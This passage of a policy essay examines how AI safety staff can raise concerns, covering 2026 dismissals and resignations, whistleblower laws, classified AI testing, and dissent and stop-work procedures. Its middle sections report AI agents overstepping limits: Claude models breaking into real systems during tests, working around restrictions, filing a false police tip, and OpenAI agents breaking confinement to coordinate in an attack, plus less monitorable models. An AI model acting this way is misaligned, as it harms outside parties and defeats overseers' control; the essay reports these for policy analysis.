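OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo that it shared with NPR "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations to bring in outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety staff work openly with outsiders.

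OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. Korbak says the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The three also deny leaking a story to The Information about less monitorable AI designs, and say they heard rumors about a board-level memo that nobody had raised with them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

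OpenAI may have had good reasons. Records of a hacking incident can contain details that would help an attacker, and an executive's inbox is private. The alleged violations also differ, which is some evidence against a single invented pretext. But the company could have given each researcher a written explanation without publishing any secrets, just as Oppenheimer was given a letter of charges. If OpenAI's policies on working with METR were still changing during the investigation, as the three say, "clear" overstates how settled those policies were.

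Whichever account is right, researchers still at OpenAI can't tell from the company's statements whether showing METR something alarming is part of their job or grounds for dismissal, so the safest choice is to say less. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

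A similar case had occurred that January, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't rule out retaliation, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove it in such a case.

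### Resignations, and fears among those who stayed

Other researchers left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported Coxon's warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to NPR, the Hugging Face attack contributed to the decision, and the resignation drew lawmakers' attention. By contrast, when Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, security officers made him promise not to tell his colleagues why.

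David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit soon afterward and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

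On October 8, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio posted *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If all safety-minded staff took his advice, dissent inside the companies would weaken, because their replacements might be less inclined to object. The advice makes more sense if staff who stay can't change much.

After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for "pacing", meaning slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean dozens or hundreds,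 so the report is better evidence that serious alarm exists than of how widespread it is. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

### What the companies changed

On September 12, days after news of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

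Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The stated purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

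Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it can't be counted as a response to a particular warning. But the staff who signed the open letter had asked for pacing four months earlier, and Wang had coined the term. Their argument had at least become company policy, whatever the reasons. The practical effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

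The companies' staff therefore got further than Szilard did. Managers heard them, and some decisions went the way they wanted. It is much harder to say how far their warnings caused those decisions, because the test incidents, lawmakers and the press also gave the companies reasons to make them.

### Did the testing incidents follow Vaughan's pattern?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies were coming to trust unreliable AI output because earlier shortcuts had done no visible harm. The programmer Simon Willison took up the argument and predicted that AI coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster. Both wrote before the summer of 2026 and worried mainly about how people deploy agents, not how developers test them.

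The incidents since then are weaker evidence for their view than they first appear. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Koch lists intrusions by OpenAI agents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. But accidents can recur without anyone relaxing a standard. The Challenger case was one of drift because officials kept reviewing the damage and formally accepting the risk.

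Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company had gone through the first three of Vaughan's steps: a sign of danger, an acknowledgment and a review.

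It did not publicly take the fourth, formal acceptance. On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken more unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal, as NASA had called foam damage, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The suspension came to light ten weeks after the first disclosure. If other tests kept live access for most of that time, the company accepted some risk in practice. One incident also suggests a different failure. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Staff could not have come to accept a deviation they had not noticed, so this was a failure at the first of the four steps, and better monitoring would have helped more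 than a greater willingness to speak up.

Drift is easier to suspect in OpenAI's handling of monitorability, the ability to follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad intentions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race toward unmonitorable AI. Two days later, according to Koch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation described as harder to monitor. Koch also alleges that OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after catching them breaking confinement to work together. In both cases, the company apparently knew of a danger and continued anyway.

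The parallel with Challenger is incomplete because NASA formally waived a written requirement, whereas no public document shows OpenAI setting a minimum level of monitorability and then lowering it. The canceled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that at least some of OpenAI's safety tests could still stop a release. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. To rule out drift, an outsider would need to know whether that model passed the same tests or easier ones.

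Late disclosure is a separate problem. Koch says OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked." Vaughan would call deliberate delay individual secrecy. It needs a different remedy from normalization, such as a legal deadline for reporting.

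### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main state law written for AI safety staff. It forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people with authority inside the company. Employers face the same demanding burden of proof as under section 211 for nuclear workers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, which might make reporting feel less futile.

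The law covers few people, however. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem is not protected. Unless the employee is reporting a violation of the act itself, the danger must also be catastrophic, meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen what happened to Hugging Face might not have met that threshold.

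Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably had jobs that qualified for protection under SB 53, but METR, a private nonprofit, is not one of the recipients the law lists. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, the law would probably not have protected that conversation. It could protect him only if he showed that concerns he had raised with managers or officials contributed to his dismissal.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, even if they do not identify a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had a similar standard for decades. In 2008 a federal appeals court explained, in the case of dismissed Park Police chief Teresa Chambers, that this standard depends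 on how likely, imminent and serious the harm is.

The proposed standard is much broader than California's, but it is still easier to meet for hazards that somebody can already demonstrate. A researcher who has seen agents planning to escape their test environment could meet it fairly easily, while one who suspects that next year's model will deceive its testers would struggle to show that the harm was likely or near, however serious it might be.

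In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. As of mid-October, the House had passed the defense bill, but in the Senate only a committee had approved it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Great American AI Act, a separate bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower section, which Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker than Grassley's bill.

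| Measure | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger | Introduced, not enacted |
| Defense bill amendment | The same, plus contractors | Proposed, with no public sign of adoption |
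| Great American AI Act | AI employees, under its own terms | Draft |

None of the federal measures would by itself let anyone disclose classified information. Hashim and colleagues describe three newer bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, none of which would override stronger state laws. A worried researcher could then warn someone outside the company who had the power to act. But this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one.

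## What classification would change for an AI safety researcher

The researchers who quit or lost their jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 could explain their worries in public because their work was not classified. Frontier AI development is still generally unclassified, as far as the public record shows. But since June the US government has classified part of its testing of the most capable models, and it has begun to influence which ones companies release.

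### How far government control had gone by December 2026

Under the White House's June order on classified testing, the director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order does not authorize a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says federal policy has shifted from making AI follow human values toward protecting it from threats such as cyberattacks. Because the testing process is built to measure hacking, it gives a researcher who suspects a model of deceiving its testers no obvious way to raise that concern.

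Outsiders can see little of how this works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework for companies is unclassified but unpublished. Leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in August, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, under its terms, companies would store a model in a high-security environment during the government's 30 days, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. The secrecy has already led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

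Access limits and logs make a model harder to steal. The limits could also keep a company's safety staff from testing the model in the last month before release, and managers could use the logs to see who had run a test nobody asked for.

The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. In July CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which organizations got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the White House said participation was voluntary (Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The administration also asked at least three companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, after they told officials they were making fast progress on it. VandeHei could not establish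 whether all of them did. He likened the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and approved of it. The episode shows that officials can take a danger seriously in secret, but it is little evidence of how they treat dissent, because no public account reveals who first raised the alarm or whether anyone disagreed.

The military is a large customer too. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its secret networks. Running a finished model on a secret network is very different from developing one in secret. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closer to secret development. It allows national security agencies to develop AI themselves when commercial products don't meet their needs, orders a plan for high-security computing centers, and offers companies help with vetting their staff.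 It also has a classified annex. None of this proves that a classified development program exists, but an agency that wanted to start one would already have much of the permission it needed.

AI companies have adopted some of the practices of classified work. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices, and Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in Constantin (2026), *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. An employee who breaks a company's security rules can lose their job but does not normally face prosecution under the Espionage Act.

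### More controls, or one central project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working in a secure facility. He did not think the government had to own the AI companies, which might work for it as defense contractors do. In November 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

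Others expect "soft nationalization", in which the government keeps adding controls to private companies and takes them over only as a last resort. The government might require reports on large training runs, station officials inside companies, approve their customers or appoint board members. They think a complete takeover is unlikely because the companies are enormous, the legal obstacles are serious and politicians fear losing the benefits of competition.

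The events of 2026 fit soft nationalization better so far. Under soft nationalization, a researcher whose employer had a Pentagon contract might test the commercial and classified versions of a model on the same day, and different laws would apply to what she found in each.

### A dropped test in four positions

Suppose a researcher discovers that her program skipped a dangerous-capability test that would have shown whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Her director dropped the test to meet a delivery date, reasoning that the previous model had passed.

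| Her position | Whom she may tell | What protects her | Who can overrule her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee on unclassified work | Managers, the company's anonymous channel, California's attorney general, federal authorities | California's SB 53, if her job and her report qualify | The chief executive and the board |
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | Almost anyone if the facts are unclassified; otherwise an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel and sometimes Congress | The Whistleblower Protection Act, with appeals to an independent board and the courts | The agency head and the president |
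| Intelligence employee | Supervisors, inspectors general and, by the official route, the intelligence committees | Intelligence whistleblower law, with no right to sue | The agency head, the director of national intelligence and the president |
| Cleared contractor | Company investigators, contract officials, an inspector general, Congress, all subject to clearance rules | Contractor whistleblower law, with a right to sue unless the customer is an intelligence agency | Her employer and its government customer |

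As a company employee, she would do best to check what her employer had promised. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the framework included the test, skipping it could violate the act, and she could report that without showing that the danger was catastrophic. Federal trade secret law would let her give confidential details to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. If the company were publicly traded, as Anthropic has been since November, securities law would also protect a report that it had misled investors about its testing.

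Civil servants have the widest choice of people to tell. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency was canceling marshals' overnight missions to save money, shortly after it warned of a hijacking plot. He complained to a supervisor and an inspector general's office without result, then told a reporter. The agency reversed the decision within about a day of the story. It later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's own secrecy regulation could not remove his whistleblower protection, because only a statute or a presidential order could do that. Classification is based on a presidential order, so he would have lost if the cancellations had been classified.

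If the facts were classified, the civil servant could still go to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblower cases. When the Special Counsel finds a disclosure likely to be true, the agency head generally has to investigate and report back, and the report goes to the president and Congress. Of the four positions, hers comes closest to a right to an answer. She could take classified information to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community had classified it and it revealed no intelligence sources or methods. The NSA belongs to the intelligence community, so information about a test built on its secret benchmark would probably not qualify.

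An intelligence employee could tell a supervisor or an inspector general about the same test and have legal protection, at least on paper. Sending it to Congress as an urgent concern would depend on whether building an AI model counts as an intelligence activity. In 2019 the Justice Department read that phrase narrowly to keep the Ukraine complaint from Congress. A complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general would also have to pass through the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, whom Trump also put in charge of the federal AI task force in October (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

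A cleared contractor's protection would depend mostly on which agency her company worked for. Two similar federal laws, one covering defense contractors and the other covering civilian agencies' contractors, protect employees who report gross mismanagement of a contract, lawbreaking related to it, or danger to the public. She would have three years to complain of reprisal to the agency's inspector general. If she got no relief within about seven months, she could go to federal court, where her employer would face the same burden of proof as under section 211. But if her company worked for the NSA, neither law would cover reports of what she learned there, and she would have only the intelligence rules to rely on.

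If the company had billed the government for a test it never ran, she could also sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, as Walter Tamosaitis did at Hanford. But secrecy can end such a case. Nira Schwartz, an engineer who lost her job at the defense contractor TRW in 1996, alleged that the company had exaggerated how well its missile-defense software could tell warheads from decoys, which TRW denied. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court, and the judge dismissed the suit.

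None of these laws would make anyone run the missing test. A contractor might not even be able to withdraw the model. The June memorandum tells agencies to make sure no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Officials have a sensible reason for this, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their software. But if the company's managers accepted the researcher's warning after delivery, they would still have to persuade their customer to let them act on it.

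### Is a disputed forecast a danger or an opinion?

The "substantial and specific danger" standard and the exclusion of policy disputes apply in all three government positions. For civil servants, a complaint about a lawful policy decision is protected only if the employee reasonably believes it reveals such a danger or another listed kind of wrongdoing. The belief can be mistaken, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably share it.

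This standard is hard to apply to AI risk. Two experts can read the same results and give estimates of the chance of disaster that differ by a factor of ten, so an official could call either estimate an opinion. In a compartmented program, almost everyone who knew the essential facts would work for the program, and few of them would be disinterested.

How the researcher words her complaint would therefore matter a great deal. If she wrote that advanced AI might kill everyone within ten years and the program should stop, an official could easily dismiss it as a policy view. Her complaint would be harder to dismiss if she wrote, "This model may help a novice make a pathogen, and nobody has checked," because that describes a severe harm and how it could happen. But she can't show how likely the harm is without the test that her director canceled. Roger Boisjoly had much the same problem the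 night before Challenger's launch.

The researcher would be safest reporting that the program's rules required the test and that someone had certified it as complete. That is a claim about what happened, and documents could settle it. The law protects federal employees who report a rule violation, even if no disaster is likely, and since 2012 it has also protected those who expose certain attempts to suppress or distort technical information. But she can report a rule violation only if a written rule exists. The June memorandum called for standard testing methods by early October. Agencies could make those methods binding, but the memorandum itself gives nobody a right to enforce it.

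The forecast may also matter less than either side thinks. Suppose the researcher puts the chance that the model will help cause an attack killing 10,000 people at 2 percent, and the director puts it at 0.1 percent. Even on the director's estimate, the expected toll is ten deaths. If a week of testing could prevent a good share of those deaths, they can agree to run the test without agreeing on the forecast.

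### What she would lose

MacLean's route, through a reporter, is the most obvious loss. If the facts are classified, a researcher who takes it risks prison.

Classification would also exclude outside evaluators unless the program cleared them. Without classification, METR could publish what it found in OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, and readers could compare its account with the company's. The classified benchmark already lacks this kind of check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role at Rocky Flats. The Federation wants federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities, to act as assessors.

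A researcher who resigned could say that she had resigned, and perhaps that she thought the program unsafe, but not what the model did. People with access to the most sensitive secrets generally have to submit their writing on related subjects for government review for the rest of their lives. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published his 1977 book on the fall of Saigon without this review. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court still made him surrender his earnings from it. In principle, reviewers may remove only what is secret, but a delay of several months can make a warning useless if the program will finish the model in six weeks.

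Classification would also make it harder for a safety researcher to move to a rival. Today a researcher who thinks her company is reckless can join another, so managers who want to keep their best people have some reason to listen. In a single national project, she would have no domestic rival to join. If several cleared contractors did the work, she could still move between them, but only while she kept her clearance.

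Some of the researcher's colleagues might never get a clearance, because with rare exceptions only US citizens can hold one, and frontier AI companies employ many people from abroad. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models. A classified program would make that kind of exclusion permanent, and fewer people would be able to notice a hazard.

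### What she might gain

An AI company has nobody quite like an inspector general, who has a legal right to see an agency's records. With an inspector general, a researcher who could say only that a test seemed to be missing might get an investigator to find the email canceling it. But the president can remove inspectors general.

Congress could hear her in secret session. Members don't need much detail to start asking questions. In July, for example, Senator Warren wrote to the Defense Department about its agreements with the eight companies (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). But for the most sensitive military programs, the defense secretary can restrict reports to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. A handful of legislators with little technical staff and no way to consult outside experts would then have to judge whether skipping the test mattered.

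Removing the profit motive would help if it also removed the deadline. Staff at a government laboratory would not lose stock options if a model shipped late, but a contractor with a performance fee would still want to finish on time, as at Hanford. Officials would also have their own reasons to hurry. The June memorandum directs agencies to make frontier models available to national security staff "without delay."

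The best argument for central control is that one authority could stop everyone. The June 12 order shows how quickly this can happen. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and, to be sure of complying, shut off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a minor way around one model's safeguards, and said so publicly while obeying. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later, after talks with the government.

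Staff in a classified program could not have disputed the halt in public, and outsiders could not have judged whether it was wise. The government was also stopping someone else's product. It would probably be slower to stop its own project after spending billions of dollars on it and promising the president results.

Suppose four companies' models share a flaw, and each company's head independently has a 50 percent chance of heeding a warning about it. All four would stop only about 6 percent of the time, while a single project with one such head would stop half the time. But the chance that at least one of the four would listen, and perhaps alert the public, is about 94 percent. Central control therefore looks better if everyone has to stop to avoid the hazard, but worse if the first step is getting anyone to take it seriously.

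### The arguments over a government project

Besides citing the power to halt, Aschenbrenner argues that private executives should not command a technology this powerful, that only the government can protect it from Chinese spies, and that a secure lead would give the United States time to work on safety. The size of that lead matters for dissent because a two-week test would use up about 4 percent of a one-year lead but nearly half of a one-month lead. With only a month's lead, a director would be much less willing to hear that the test was necessary.

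Critics of a Manhattan Project for AI say it would provoke the race it was meant to win. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that secret, centralized development would concentrate power in a few hands, increase public suspicion and draw the United States into a contest with China that it might lose. They prefer the Apollo program as a model because it was public and civilian. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

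Openness let investigators publish the memos and emails of Boisjoly and Rodney Rocha within months, so later staff could learn from them, although it had not made NASA's managers listen to the two engineers. Szilard's petition, by contrast, stayed secret for twelve years.

Government control and secrecy are also separate choices. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership because he does not trust oligarchs with a weapon of mass destruction, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control altogether. Most of the losses described here come from classification rather than government ownership. A publicly owned laboratory that did unclassified work would give its researchers civil servants' protections, including MacLean's freedom to talk to a reporter.

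The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that an AI project with a lead over its rivals would use it to be more cautious. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project's scientists had no German rival. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Los Alamos never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after Germany surrendered.

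## Dissent procedures and stop-work authority for a classified AI program

Whistleblower law may protect a researcher who reports that her program skipped a safety test, but it doesn't require anyone to run the test. Some agencies have procedures that require managers to review and answer technical objections. Some employers also let any worker stop a dangerous job immediately. An AI program could adopt both practices without making anything public.

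### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, created its dissent process in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. A differing professional opinion, or DPO, is a formal written disagreement with a position the agency has already adopted. Staff who object to a draft can use a quicker route called non-concurrence. The NRC (2023) sets out the DPO process in a management directive:

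1. An employee or contractor normally discusses the disagreement with managers first. If that fails, they submit a form that describes the agency's position, their own view and the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course. They can also suggest reviewers.
2. A program manager decides within about 10 business days whether the objection qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
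3. A panel, normally of three people, takes the case. One member comes from the submitter's list, if there is one. The chair can't be the submitter's boss or their boss's boss, and the members should have relevant expertise.
4. The panel agrees on a written summary of the issues with the submitter, investigates, and reports within 75 business days.
5. The head of the responsible office makes a decision within 30 business days and explains it in writing.
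6. An employee can appeal to the NRC's top career official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal.

The panel is fairly independent, but its recommendations don't bind anyone. The person who decides usually runs the office that produced the disputed document, so the submitter may not get an independent decision until the appeal.

Someone who wants to stay unnamed can give an unsigned DPO to a manager who agrees to act as a surrogate and relay questions and answers. This protects the author less than full anonymity would, because the surrogate knows who the author is and colleagues in a small team may guess. A DPO can contain classified information if staff mark and store it properly, so secrecy would not prevent an AI program from copying the process.

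Speed is a bigger problem. The targets allow 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or more than ten months including the time to file the appeal. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) found in *Stifling Dissent*, a POGO report on six agencies, that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, when the target was 120. One DPO concerned the NRC's handling of the long-running risk that debris could clog a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. Leeds appointed the panel in November 2008 (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008), and papers released by the NRC (2010) show the appeal still in progress the following July.

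Some decisions take effect long before a panel can report. After one of two emergency generators exploded at a reactor in Arizona, the NRC let the owner keep the reactor running for up to 62 days with only the remaining generator. NRC staff filed DPOs against this decision (Lochbaum 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). Even a panel that met today's target would report after the 62 days had passed. The directive tells managers to act sooner if a DPO appears to involve immediate danger, but the managers judge whether it does. Filing a DPO also doesn't excuse the submitter from carrying out the decision.

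### How often NRC staff dissent, and what happens to them

The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs over the previous decade, or two to three a year. Between 2010 and 2018, staff filed an average of slightly over three DPOs a year and used non-concurrence almost 15 times a year. The agency has roughly 3,000 employees.

The DPO process can work, but the NRC doesn't appear to publish how often a DPO changes a decision. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach say that policy changes, clarifications and commendations are not uncommon results. In 2019, for example, an employee who had objected to the NRC's position on a new kind of reactor fuel lost at first but appealed, and the agency's top career official credited him with several important changes to its processes.

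Many people who used the two processes say they suffered for it. Three-quarters of surveyed staff who had filed non-concurrences reported worse performance reviews, and 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32 percent thought managers had fully considered their views. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed DPOs, every respondent reported some negative consequence.

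These percentages come from very few people. Pedersen (2018), who had managed the NRC's dissent programs for years, examined the surveys in *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns*. The NRC at first withheld the whole study, then released a version in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) that leaves out the number of respondents because readers might have been able to identify them. Pedersen found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years. The inspector general had confirmed that several employees received lower ratings soon after objecting, but could not establish that the objections were the reason.

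The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how much punishment took place, but they show what people who have dissented are likely to tell their colleagues. In a 2015 agency-wide survey, about 62 percent of staff were willing to use one of the processes and 15 percent were not. Of those unwilling, 82 percent feared negative consequences. The NRC regulates reactors but doesn't build them. At an organization that builds AI models, a DPO could delay the work of the dissenter's own colleagues, who would have more reason to resent it.

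### The Energy and State Department versions

The Energy Department ordered its own DPO process in 2005, after reviewing the loss of Columbia and a near miss at a commercial reactor. The department's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environmental, Safety, and Health* (2011) requires employees to try routine channels first. Since 1971, diplomats have used the State Department's simpler Dissent Channel to send disagreements about foreign policy to the secretary's planning staff, who must reply but don't have to resolve the dispute.

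| | NRC | Energy Department | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and subcontractors | Direct-hire employees |
| Who reviews the objection | Usually a panel of three | A panel, sometimes of one | Policy planning staff |
| Target for an answer | 135 business days | 80 days | Usually 60 days |
| Right to appeal | Employees only | Employees and contractors | None |
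| Known use | About three a year | Not published | Five to ten a year |

One Energy Department rule improves on the NRC's by requiring a manager who wants to depart from the panel's recommendations to get a senior official's approval. But that manager can be an employee of the contractor whose work is in dispute.

The Department of Energy lists a separate official to receive differing professional opinions (DPOs) about nuclear weapons facilities, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Differing Professional Opinions (DPO) Process* gives guidance for handling them. A formal dissent process can therefore exist inside a secret weapons complex. The department publishes no figures on the process's use or results, so it is unclear whether it works there.

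The department has rarely penalized contractors for retaliating against employees, which would discourage many people from using the process. The Project On Government Oversight's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers* quotes a contractor's employee as saying, "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them."

The State Department publishes neither the number of dissents nor their results. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that replies often restated existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who criticized the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, heard long afterward that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks." Investigators have confirmed retaliation in a few cases. In the 1990s, the ambassador to Ireland punished two subordinates for using the channel. She was reprimanded but kept her job. Investigators did not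 substantiate complaints of retaliation from 2014 and 2015.

A message through the channel can at least reach senior officials quickly. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, which it did about a month later. An AI program might benefit from a similar direct route for urgent warnings, alongside a slower process for settling technical disputes.

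Congress may not see what dissenters wrote, however. In 1975 a House committee demanded a memo by Thomas Boyatt, who had criticized American policy before Turkey's invasion of Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger instead gave the committee a document that mixed pieces of Boyatt's memo with other material. The original did not become public for more than 30 years. A law entitling the congressional committees to the full text of each dissent could prevent this in a classified AI program.

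### Stop-work authority and Toyota's cord

When someone files a differing professional opinion (DPO), the disputed activity usually continues until the dispute is resolved. Stop-work authority lets workers halt an activity they believe is dangerous, pending review. They need only a good reason for concern, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the rocket would fail.

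The Department of Energy's safety rule for its contractors, *10 C.F.R. Part 851*, allows workers to stop work when they discover an imminent danger or another serious hazard to employees. The secretary of energy can also order a contractor to stop. Each contractor writes its own procedures, and typically a manager lets work resume once someone has dealt with the hazard.

There is no national count of how often workers use this authority or how often they are right. In one large stoppage, in July 2016, the council representing Hanford's unions halted work at the site's waste tanks over chemical vapors, and the contractor agreed to supply more workers with bottled air. The unions could act together, which is much easier than one person stopping a job alone. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, everyone had stop-work authority, but nobody used it when a pressure test gave worrying results.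 The rig exploded hours later, killing 11 people.

The existing rules would not help an AI researcher much, because they cover physical danger to workers. A model that might help someone make a pathogen doesn't endanger the person testing it. The Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* upheld a worker's right to refuse a task they reasonably believed could kill or seriously injure them. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, this right lets workers refuse only their own work and doesn't let them halt a whole project.

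Toyota gives its assembly workers wider authority. Anyone on the line who sees a defect or a danger can pull a cord or press a button to call a team leader. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. The team leader can restart it once the problem is under control.

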